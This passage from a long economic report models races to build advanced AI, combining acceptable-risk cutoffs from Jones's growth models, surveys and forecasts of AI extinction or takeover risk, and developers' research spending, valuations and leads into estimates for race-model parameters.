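Wage studies mostly cover risks no larger than the one in the top row. One person would accept a 10% risk in exchange for double the income and another would refuse it for any amount of money, even though both would demand the same extra pay for a slightly dangerous job.

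### The payoff ratios that follow

In a richer version of Jones's model, consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and people can expect to live 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, but there is a single risk of extinction at the start. The planner should accept that risk if it is below

1 − (well-being without AI)/(well-being with AI).

Jones's cutoff is the threshold q* from the simplest race model. Extinction destroys D, the well-being that people would have had without AI, and success adds W, the difference between well-being with AI and without it. Each cutoff therefore implies a ratio of D to W equal to (1 − q*)/q*. The table gives each cutoff and its ratio.

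| Utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic | 35%, ratio 1.9 | 93%, ratio 0.07 | 57%, ratio 0.7 |
| γ = 2 | 4.9%, ratio 19 | 7.1%, ratio 13 | 29%, ratio 2.4 |
| γ = 3 | 1.9%, ratio 52 | 2.6%, ratio 37 | 26.5%, ratio 2.8 |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because well-being has a limit. The planner should accept a much larger risk, more than one in four, if AI halves mortality, raising life expectancy to 200 years. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they do not lose value as people get richer.

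These ratios fall on both sides of the thresholds in the race models. In the main example from Roussel and colleagues, restraint becomes an equilibrium at a ratio of 1.6 and the only equilibrium at 8.9. If losing the race would leave a state about where it is now, ratios of 19 and 52 are well inside the harmony regime. Ratios of 1.9, 2.4 and 2.8 are in the coordination regime, and at 0.7 both states race.

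The value of a year of life is uncertain too. Kearsley puts it at $611,000 at a 3% discount rate, about 11 times the $56,000 that Jones later gave for consumption per person in 2023. If v is 11, the cutoff for 10% growth and a γ of 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.8%. In the simpler model, the planner should then never use an AI with a δ of 1%, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting or spending more on safety could make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. His planner has no rivals, although *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) later added a race.

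### How much safety is worth buying

Jones's 2025 paper takes it as given that someone will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Let s be the share of income spent on reducing the risk. At the best level of spending, s/(1 − s) equals three numbers multiplied together:

- The percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks this is at least 0.01.
- The risk of extinction, for which he uses 1%.
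- The value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million.

The product is 1.8%, so even this cautious calculation supports spending nearly 2% of GDP.

The full model gives a much larger answer. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives best annual spending of between 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if people also care about a future population as large as today's.

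Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the runs supported spending 8.1% of GDP. About 65% supported spending at least 1%, but a third supported spending nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Jones compares these figures with the response to COVID-19. The United States in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At today's incomes, 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. The implied value of a life depends on how many deaths the lost activity prevented. If it lowered the average person's risk by 0.3 percentage points, the country paid about $1.1 million per life saved; if by 0.03 points, it paid about $11 million, close to the official value. Jones notes that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal.

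### Whose loss counts

These calculations all take the point of view of an average person or a benevolent planner. The people who decide whether to race may count different losses and gains.

A firm that cares only about profit, like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion now and would be worth $5 trillion if it won. Its possible loss, D, is then $1 trillion and its possible gain, W, is $4 trillion, so the firm would accept a risk of up to 80%.

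Suppose a chief executive, who would also die in an extinction, consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American and would consume ten times that much after winning. In Jones's formula with a γ of 2, death is about 7,800 times as bad as the extra consumption is good, because someone that rich gains almost nothing from more money. With logarithmic utility, the ratio is only 5.6, and the executive would accept a risk of death of up to 15%. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) comments on the result for logarithmic utility: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?"

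The executive might also hope to live longer. If winning would add 20 years to the 40 the executive has left, then D is 40 years, W is 20 and the threshold is 33%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

A government might count its citizens' lives and incomes. Suppose winning the race would double GDP per person, adding $85,000 a year for the rest of an average American's life. By Kearsley's figures, a 40-year-old's remaining life is 23.1 years after discounting, so the gain is 23.1 × $85,000, or about $2 million per person. The loss from extinction is $14.2 million per person, about 7 times as much.

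The next table extends this example, with every life valued at the US figure and an assumed world population 25 times that of the United States.

| Whose losses count | Whose gains count | D/W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Shareholders | 0.25 | 80% |
| An executive, in years of life | The executive | 2 | 33% |
| US citizens | US citizens | 7 | 12% |
| US citizens and one future generation | US citizens | 22 | 4.4% |
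| All humanity | US citizens | 181 | 0.5% |
| All humanity | All humanity | 7 | 12% |

The row with one future generation follows Jones's 2025 paper, in which caring about a future population as large as today's triples the loss. Counting more people raises the ratio only if they share the loss but not the prize. A government that cares about foreigners' deaths and expects only its own citizens to benefit from AI should be extremely cautious. If it expects AI to make the whole world richer, the ratio is the same as when it counts only its own citizens.

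### Future generations and the size of the prize

Counting future generations creates the same problem, because it increases W as well as D. Extinction would prevent all future lives, which seems to make D enormous, but a safe superintelligence might make those lives far better or more numerous.

Let F be the value of the whole future without superintelligence, and suppose winning would multiply it by k. The loss from extinction is F and the prize is (k − 1)F, so D/W is 1/(k − 1), however large F is. If winning would double the value of the future, the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The ratio is 10 if winning would increase that value by only 10%, and about 0.001 if winning would multiply it by 1,000.

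Jones found that giving more weight to later years can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends life. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend life, but raises it from about 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality.

One reply is that holding back may only delay the prize. Suppose the future after superintelligence would last a million years, with constant annual value. A ten-year pause would then lose a hundred-thousandth of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. The ratio near 1 applies when the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, as in the q* model.

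Another reply is that real decision-makers do not reason this way. Shulman and Thornley argue that most people have limited concern for whether future generations exist, and that a democratic government would lose voters' support if it imposed extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Voters should likewise care little about a prize that consists mainly of future lives. For a government that answers to its citizens, the figures for people now alive are probably a better guide to both D and W.

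### The case for speed

People alive today may also have a strong reason to want superintelligence soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence increases life expectancy if the risk of immediate extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. D is 40 years and W is 1,360 years, so D/W is about 0.03.

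That result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33% on average. It would be 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60, so older people have more reason to hurry than younger people.

Bostrom's model also assumes that people care only about their own years of life. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people care about their children and the world's survival too. If someone valued humanity's survival at ten times their own remaining 40 years, D would be 440 years. The threshold would still be 76% for a life of 1,400 years, but would fall to about 4% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

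The 97% figure comes from comparing building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Evaluating a pause means comparing the deaths during the delay with the lives that extra safety would save. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would save lives on balance only if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

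Bostrom found that if safety improves with time, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can make the fastest progress on safety once they have the actual system to study.

### The value a decision-maker acts on

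Valuation can give a rough magnitude for D. If the prize is only money and γ is 2 or 3, extinction is roughly 10 to 50 times as bad for ordinary people as winning is good. That is enough to rule out models in which extinction is about as bad for a typical citizen as losing a market. The ratio is much lower if people are less risk averse or expect AI to give them much longer lives.

These valuations do not establish which value a president or chief executive acts on. Their decision to race does not reveal it either, because in the q* model, joining a rival who is already building is the better choice for any value of D.

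Even an official value may have no effect on policy. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the EPA stopped counting the benefits of lives saved when it evaluates air pollution rules. It had valued each life at about $11.7 million.

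## Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe

A race model needs estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Nobody can measure the probability, so modellers rely on surveys, forecasts and the judgement of individual researchers. Estimates of it range from below 1% to above 70%, partly because they refer to different events, periods and conditions.

### What AI researchers answered

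*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, and 15% of those contacted took part.

Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The means and numbers of respondents below come from Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

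| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

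The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A modeller's choice between the mean and the median can change the result. With the first question's median of 5%, a catastrophe must be 19 times as bad as winning is good for restraint to be an equilibrium in the simplest model. With the mean of 16.2%, it must be only about 5 times as bad.

The wording also affected the estimates. The second question's median was twice the first's, though it should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should hold similar views. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

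None of the questions separates extinction from disempowerment. Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. The right catastrophe cost, D, to use with their answers depends on how large that part is. If a researcher answers 10% but assigns only 2 percentage points to extinction, multiplying the full 10% by the value of everyone's lives would overstate the expected loss of life fivefold.

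### Forecasters and insiders

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions) how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the tournament's median estimates. Gan cites an estimate from Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. A later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives figures from the forecasting site Metaculus and the philosopher Toby Ord. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent statements by Evan Hubinger (Anthropic's head of alignment), Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams (OpenAI).

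| Who | Event | Time span or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | About 10% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% |
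| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 (as reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Samotsvety's estimate is 66 times the superforecasters' median, although both groups were chosen for their skill at forecasting. Some of that gap could be because they forecast different events, since an AI could take over without killing everyone. The statements from 2026 give higher probabilities over shorter periods, but they come from a few people who chose to speak publicly, so they don't show what a typical researcher now believes.

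Two surveys from 2026 reused the first question from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% beforehand. These people had chosen to attend, the question had an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question. Their answers probably reflect the published surveys in their training data, so they add little independent evidence.

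Models such as Fudenberg and Koh's need a hazard rate, so the time span of each estimate matters. If the danger were the same every year, Samotsvety's 25% by 2100 would mean a hazard of about 0.4% a year, Hubinger's 10% about 1%, and Williams's 70% about 40%. In the annual example used earlier, firms prefer pacing to racing once the hazard of a race exceeds 5% a year. But the danger is unlikely to be constant. If all of Samotsvety's 25% fell in the two years around the arrival of superintelligence, the hazard in those years would be about 14% a year, well above the 5% cutoff.

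### Overall probability and added risk

Most of these estimates are overall probabilities, averaged over everything the expert thinks might happen, including a reckless race, a careful one, a treaty, and a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI. But a player deciding whether to race needs to know how much its own racing would add to the risk.

Suppose two researchers both expect the United States and China to race, and both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in a survey. One thinks advanced AI is dangerous however slowly people build it, and that the risk would still be 19% if both countries held back. The other thinks haste is the main danger, and that the risk would fall to 5%. Racing therefore adds 1 percentage point of risk in the first researcher's view and 15 points in the second's.

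In the earlier example from RAND's model, accelerating alone is worth a fifth of the prize gap. If a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as the prize gap is large, an added risk of 1 percentage point creates an expected loss of a tenth of the prize gap, so each country accelerates and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With an added risk of 15 percentage points, the expected loss is one and a half times the prize gap, so the game is a coordination game and restraint can last.

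| | Researcher who blames the technology | Researcher who blames haste |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if either country races | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if both hold back | 19% | 5% |
| Added risk | 1 point | 15 points |
| Expected loss from accelerating | 0.1 prize gaps | 1.5 prize gaps |
| Gain from accelerating | 0.2 prize gaps | 0.2 prize gaps |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

The same difference can determine whether a country deploys when its rival is about to. In Tan's example, which also has a 20% catastrophe probability, the country would wait only if holding back removed more than about 5.3 percentage points of risk. It would therefore deploy if holding back removed 1 point and wait if it removed 15.

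Modellers sometimes treat an overall probability of catastrophe as the added risk. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, use their survey-based 15% as the difference in risk between racing and pausing.

The overall probability of catastrophe comes closest to what a model needs when holding back means that nobody builds superintelligence, because restraint then removes the whole risk. But the model still needs the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds it. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then, and no danger if nobody does, the catastrophe probability q is 20%. Respondents had to assume that the technology would exist for only one of the four survey questions, the one about long-run effects.

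### Estimates under stated conditions

A few people have estimated the risk under different policies. The research group AI Futures Project did so for a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. According to Gan, the example has three leading companies and an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The group put the probability of catastrophe at 75% if the companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

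In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover in five scenarios, from Plan A, with the most political will to deal with the danger, to Plan E, with almost no dedicated effort. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power. Charbel Raphael posted a table on the Alignment Forum that combines these risks with the chance of each scenario.

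| Plan | Chance of scenario | Takeover risk in that scenario | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| All | 100% | | 38.15% |

The overall figure of 38% does not show that the risk varies by 68 percentage points between the best and worst scenarios. If efforts to win support moved the world from Plan D to Plan C, the risk would fall by 25 points.

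Both sets of numbers are personal judgements, not results from a statistical model. They also compare whole scenarios, and a world with the political will for Plan A may be safer for other reasons too, such as better relations between governments. A rule that binds every company also removes more risk than one company can remove alone. In Gan's model, which takes the 75% as given, the risk falls to 57% if one of three labs slows to the best common pace, and to 6% if all three do.

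Still, the estimated differences would matter even after a heavy discount. If one country's racing caused only a tenth of the 35-point difference between AI Futures Project's two figures, it would add 3.5 percentage points of risk. In the same RAND example, the game would then become a coordination game once the loss from a catastrophe was about 6 times the prize gap.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected conditional estimates from a larger group of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 kinds if current trends continue. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimates stayed above 10% for five kinds, including dangerous capabilities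 and the centralisation of power, and above 5% for all 24.

These figures do not belong in a formula that treats catastrophe as extinction, because the study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is about 1/47,000 of the $4.7 quadrillion that official figures imply for the value of all American lives.

The 2023 survey also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if the change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The answers reflect AI's benefits as well as its dangers, so a researcher might choose faster progress while believing that it adds risk. But if racing added a large risk, we would expect a consensus that a general slowdown would help, and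 the survey shows no sign of one.

### Reasons for doubt

People's answers can change enormously with how a question is asked. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that such tiny estimates lie behind the survey's 5%, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher answers.

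Worried researchers may also have been more likely to respond. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this possibility in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results. He calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to take part, about 20% of all researchers would put at least a 10% chance on an outcome like extinction, compared with 40% of respondents.

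AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has evidence against a bias that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Committed campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the median, though there may still be some bias in the higher answers.

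Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. If people who know those ideas give higher estimates, the ideas may have persuaded them, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate these explanations.

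Superforecasters have a better record than most experts on questions about the near future, while AI researchers know more about the technology. Neither group has a record of predicting human extinction, because it has never happened. But we can check some of the researchers' other predictions. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years. AI reached that level in about three years, and in October 2026 Klainerman asked whether it would make mathematicians obsolete. An error about speed does not show that the 5% estimate is too low, but respondents who expected decades of warning may have assumed more time for safety work than there will be.

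Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different objection, that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts society from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a reason to ask researchers about other things too, but it isn't evidence that their estimates are too high.

### Why use the numbers anyway

Grace argues that policymakers cannot speed up or regulate a technology without guessing how large its benefits and harms will be, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She recommends treating the survey answers as rough estimates and a reason for more careful analysis.

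A race model should therefore be tested across the whole range of estimates to see whether the result changes. In the simplest model, each estimate can be used as the value of q. With the earlier ratio of 7 for a government that counts only its own citizens, restraint is an equilibrium if q is above a threshold of about 12%. The median AI researcher's estimate is below that threshold and Samotsvety's is above it, so the result depends on whom the government believes. With Jones's ratio of 52, the threshold is 1.9%, and every estimate in the two tables of surveys and forecasts above exceeds it except the superforecasters' 0.38%.

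## Financial and capability data: research spending, the prize and the lead

Race models also need values for the research cost, the prize gap and the lead. Company accounts are a fairly good guide to the research cost, now that reporters have obtained OpenAI's audited figures and Anthropic has published its own for a stock market listing. The accounts are a much weaker guide to the prize gap. Evidence on the lead comes mostly from tests of the AI models.

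### What developers spend on research

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Of that, $19.2 billion went to research and development, up from $7.8 billion in 2024. TechSpot puts the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly the cost of running models for customers, at $7.5 billion.

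*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. The $9.7 billion must include more than computing, because the company's entire bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It is probably the whole research budget, including staff.

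| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $13 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Research and development | $19.2 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Serving customers | $7.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

Computing seems to account for half to two-thirds of research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for training and research in 2024, which was roughly half of its research budget. Subtracting the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's total computing bill leaves at most $6.5 billion for research, or two-thirds of its $9.7 billion in research spending.

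Net losses are no guide to research costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion. But $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as notes that convert into shares, so the recorded loss grew as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss was only $0.7 billion.

OpenAI's spending has grown since 2025. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $10 billion, so costs were about $21 billion. If research still takes the 56% share it had in 2025, OpenAI spends close to $50 billion a year on it. Anthropic's research spending works out at about $19 billion a year. The research cost, K, for one leading developer is therefore roughly $20 billion to $50 billion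 a year.

A single training run costs much less than a developer's total research computing. Using documents from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most research computing spending goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025. If the same pattern holds there, its final runs that year cost less than about $2 billion in total. A modeller who sets K to the cost of one run therefore understates the cost of leading. The error may be smaller for a follower, which can skip some experiments because the leader's success has already shown which approaches work.

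Total investment in AI data centres, by contrast, overstates K. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, and part of that served customers.

None of these figures separates safety work from other research. The two would be hard to separate, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. If safety work had used 5% of Anthropic's computing power, the share Gan assumes, it would have cost about $450 million in the first half of 2026, or less than 3% of revenue.

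### How much of this a slowdown would save

Anthropic can no longer avoid much of its future spending, so that spending does not count towards K. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade. It must pay about 80% of that, or $414 billion, however little computing it uses.

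A developer that slowed its research could use the freed computing power to serve customers. Anthropic's prospectus describes future demand for advanced AI as "limited principally by the availability of compute". In the first half of 2026, each dollar the company spent on serving customers brought in $6.80 of revenue. If it had moved half of its research computing to serving customers and sold it at the same rate, its revenue would have been about $22 billion higher.

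The real gain would be much smaller, because Anthropic would have had to cut prices to sell that much and its products would soon have fallen behind. But research could still cost more in lost sales than in computing bills.

### Why a company's value is not the prize gap

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so the company was worth about $1.7 trillion. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

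A company's share price is an average over possible outcomes, including the one where it comes second, so these figures are not direct estimates of the prize. Let A be the company's value if it finishes first and B its value if it finishes second. If its chance of finishing first is p, its shares should be worth pA + (1 − p)B in total. With an even chance, a value of $1.7 trillion fits an A of $3.4 trillion and a B of zero, where the prize gap, A − B, is $3.4 trillion. It fits equally well with an A of $1.8 trillion and a B of $1.6 trillion, where the gap is $0.2 trillion.

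Comparing two companies narrows the range a little. Suppose that either Anthropic or OpenAI must finish first, that investors agree on the chance p that it will be Anthropic, and that each place is worth the same to both companies. Their values then add up to A + B, which is $2.95 trillion, and differ by (2p − 1)(A − B), which is $0.45 trillion. The prize gap is therefore

A − B = $0.45 trillion/(2p − 1).

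| Chance that Anthropic finishes first | Value of first place | Value of second place | Prize gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | $2.9 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 70% | $2.0 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 100% | $1.7 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $0.45 trillion |

The gap cannot exceed $2.95 trillion, because share values cannot fall below zero. The lower limit is much less certain. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, and the gap could have been as small as $0.2 trillion. The calculation also leaves out Google and every other developer that might win.

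Estimates of what AI could add to the whole economy don't measure the prize gap either. Jones's scenario of 10% growth would add more than $2 trillion to US output of about $28 trillion in the first year. But much of the gain would go to customers, and they might get most of it whichever developer finished first.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The prize gap depends on how long the leader stays ahead. Positions in the AI market have changed quickly so far. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

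Part of that reversal comes from accounting. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some channels, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 explains in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI was also recovering by then, and its revenue grew by nearly 50% in that quarter after it released new models and cut prices. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had for a time compared poorly with its rivals'. Second place has not been a disaster for either company, and leads in product quality seem to last months at most.

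Chinese developers have also stayed fairly close. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so they limit how long an American company can charge high prices for a given level of ability.

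This gives a low estimate of the prize gap. If a developer's lead lasts seven months, and Anthropic would lose all its sales without it, the lead is worth seven months of sales. At the third-quarter rate, that is $39 billion, or about $33 billion after the cost of serving customers. A three-month lead is worth about $14 billion after the same costs. These figures are around a hundredth of the largest gap consistent with the share prices.

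The low estimate assumes that followers will keep catching up. They might not if AI takes over AI research, because the leader's systems could then improve themselves faster than a rival's, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Mowshowitz describes this recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and he reads the company's filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The same seven-month lead could be worth $33 billion if followers keep catching up, or most of the market if self-improvement stops them from doing so.

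### What a lead in months means in the models

Race models use their own scales for the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice depends only on the lead divided by σ, the amount of luck, so we can measure the lead and σ in months. The table gives the frontrunner's chance for a seven-month lead, like the average American lead, and for a three-month lead, which might be more typical between two American companies.

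| Luck (σ) in months | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% |
| 6 | 62% | 76% |
| 12 | 56% | 64% |

In that model's main example, a frontrunner may pause while the laggard races once the frontrunner's chance of winning passes 79%. If racing gains a state about eight months, a seven-month lead is enough for this when σ, which measures the role of luck, is below about five months. If luck plays a larger role, the United States and China are close enough that they would either both race or both pause.

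σ is easy to overestimate here. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not add to σ if it affects both countries equally. A forecaster might have no idea whether AGI is 2 years away or 10 and still be fairly sure that the United States would reach it first.

Armstrong and colleagues' model instead compares the lead with the delay that complete safety would cause. A seven-month lead is 0.58 on their scale if full precautions would add a year, and 0.19 if they would add three. At an enmity of 0.5, with capabilities known to both teams, the leader would take no risk in the first case and a 61% risk of disaster in the second. No capability index measures how much time full precautions would add.

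An index based on released models may also misstate the lead, because it leaves out more advanced internal models. A small gap in benchmark scores does not mean that the leader and follower have nearly equal chances of finishing first, because a follower that learns from the leader's released models can catch up quickly without being able to overtake.

### The magnitudes side by side

To compare the costs with the prize, we have to choose whose gains and losses count. The next table makes the comparison for a developer that cares only about its own value and for a US government that cares about its citizens. The last row shows the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by an added risk of 1 percentage point. For the developer, that cost is the company's market value. For the government, it is the official value of all American lives, $4.7 quadrillion.

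| | Developer | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost per year | $20 billion to $50 billion | $1 trillion, as a generous upper limit |
| Prize gap | $14 billion to $2.8 trillion | $12 trillion to $650 trillion |
| Expected loss from 1 point of added risk | $17 billion | $47 trillion |

The government's lower figure for the prize gap uses Jones's 10% growth and assumes the second-place country reaches it seven months after the winner. Coming second would then leave US output about 4% lower each year than coming first, or $1.2 trillion a year at today's output and $12 trillion over ten years. The upper figure comes from the earlier example in which winning doubles GDP per person, and assumes the loser gains nothing.

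For the government, research costs little compared with the expected loss from a catastrophe. Even $1 trillion a year is only about 2% of the expected loss from 1 percentage point of added risk. One developer's $50 billion equals the expected loss if racing adds about 0.001 percentage points of risk. Modellers who study governments can therefore usually leave out the research cost, K.

The prize gap matters far more, because its range is wide enough to change which game the countries are in. In the earlier example from RAND's model, accelerating alone is worth a fifth of the prize gap. At the low end that is $2.4 trillion, far below the $47 trillion expected loss, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. At the high end it is $130 trillion, more than the expected loss, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

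For a developer that cares only about its own value, however, a year of research costs more than the expected loss from a 1-percentage-point risk of losing the whole company. A model of such firms that includes their losses in a catastrophe but leaves out research spending therefore omits the larger cost. If the prize gap is in the trillions, even several years of K is small by comparison.

### When research cost matters

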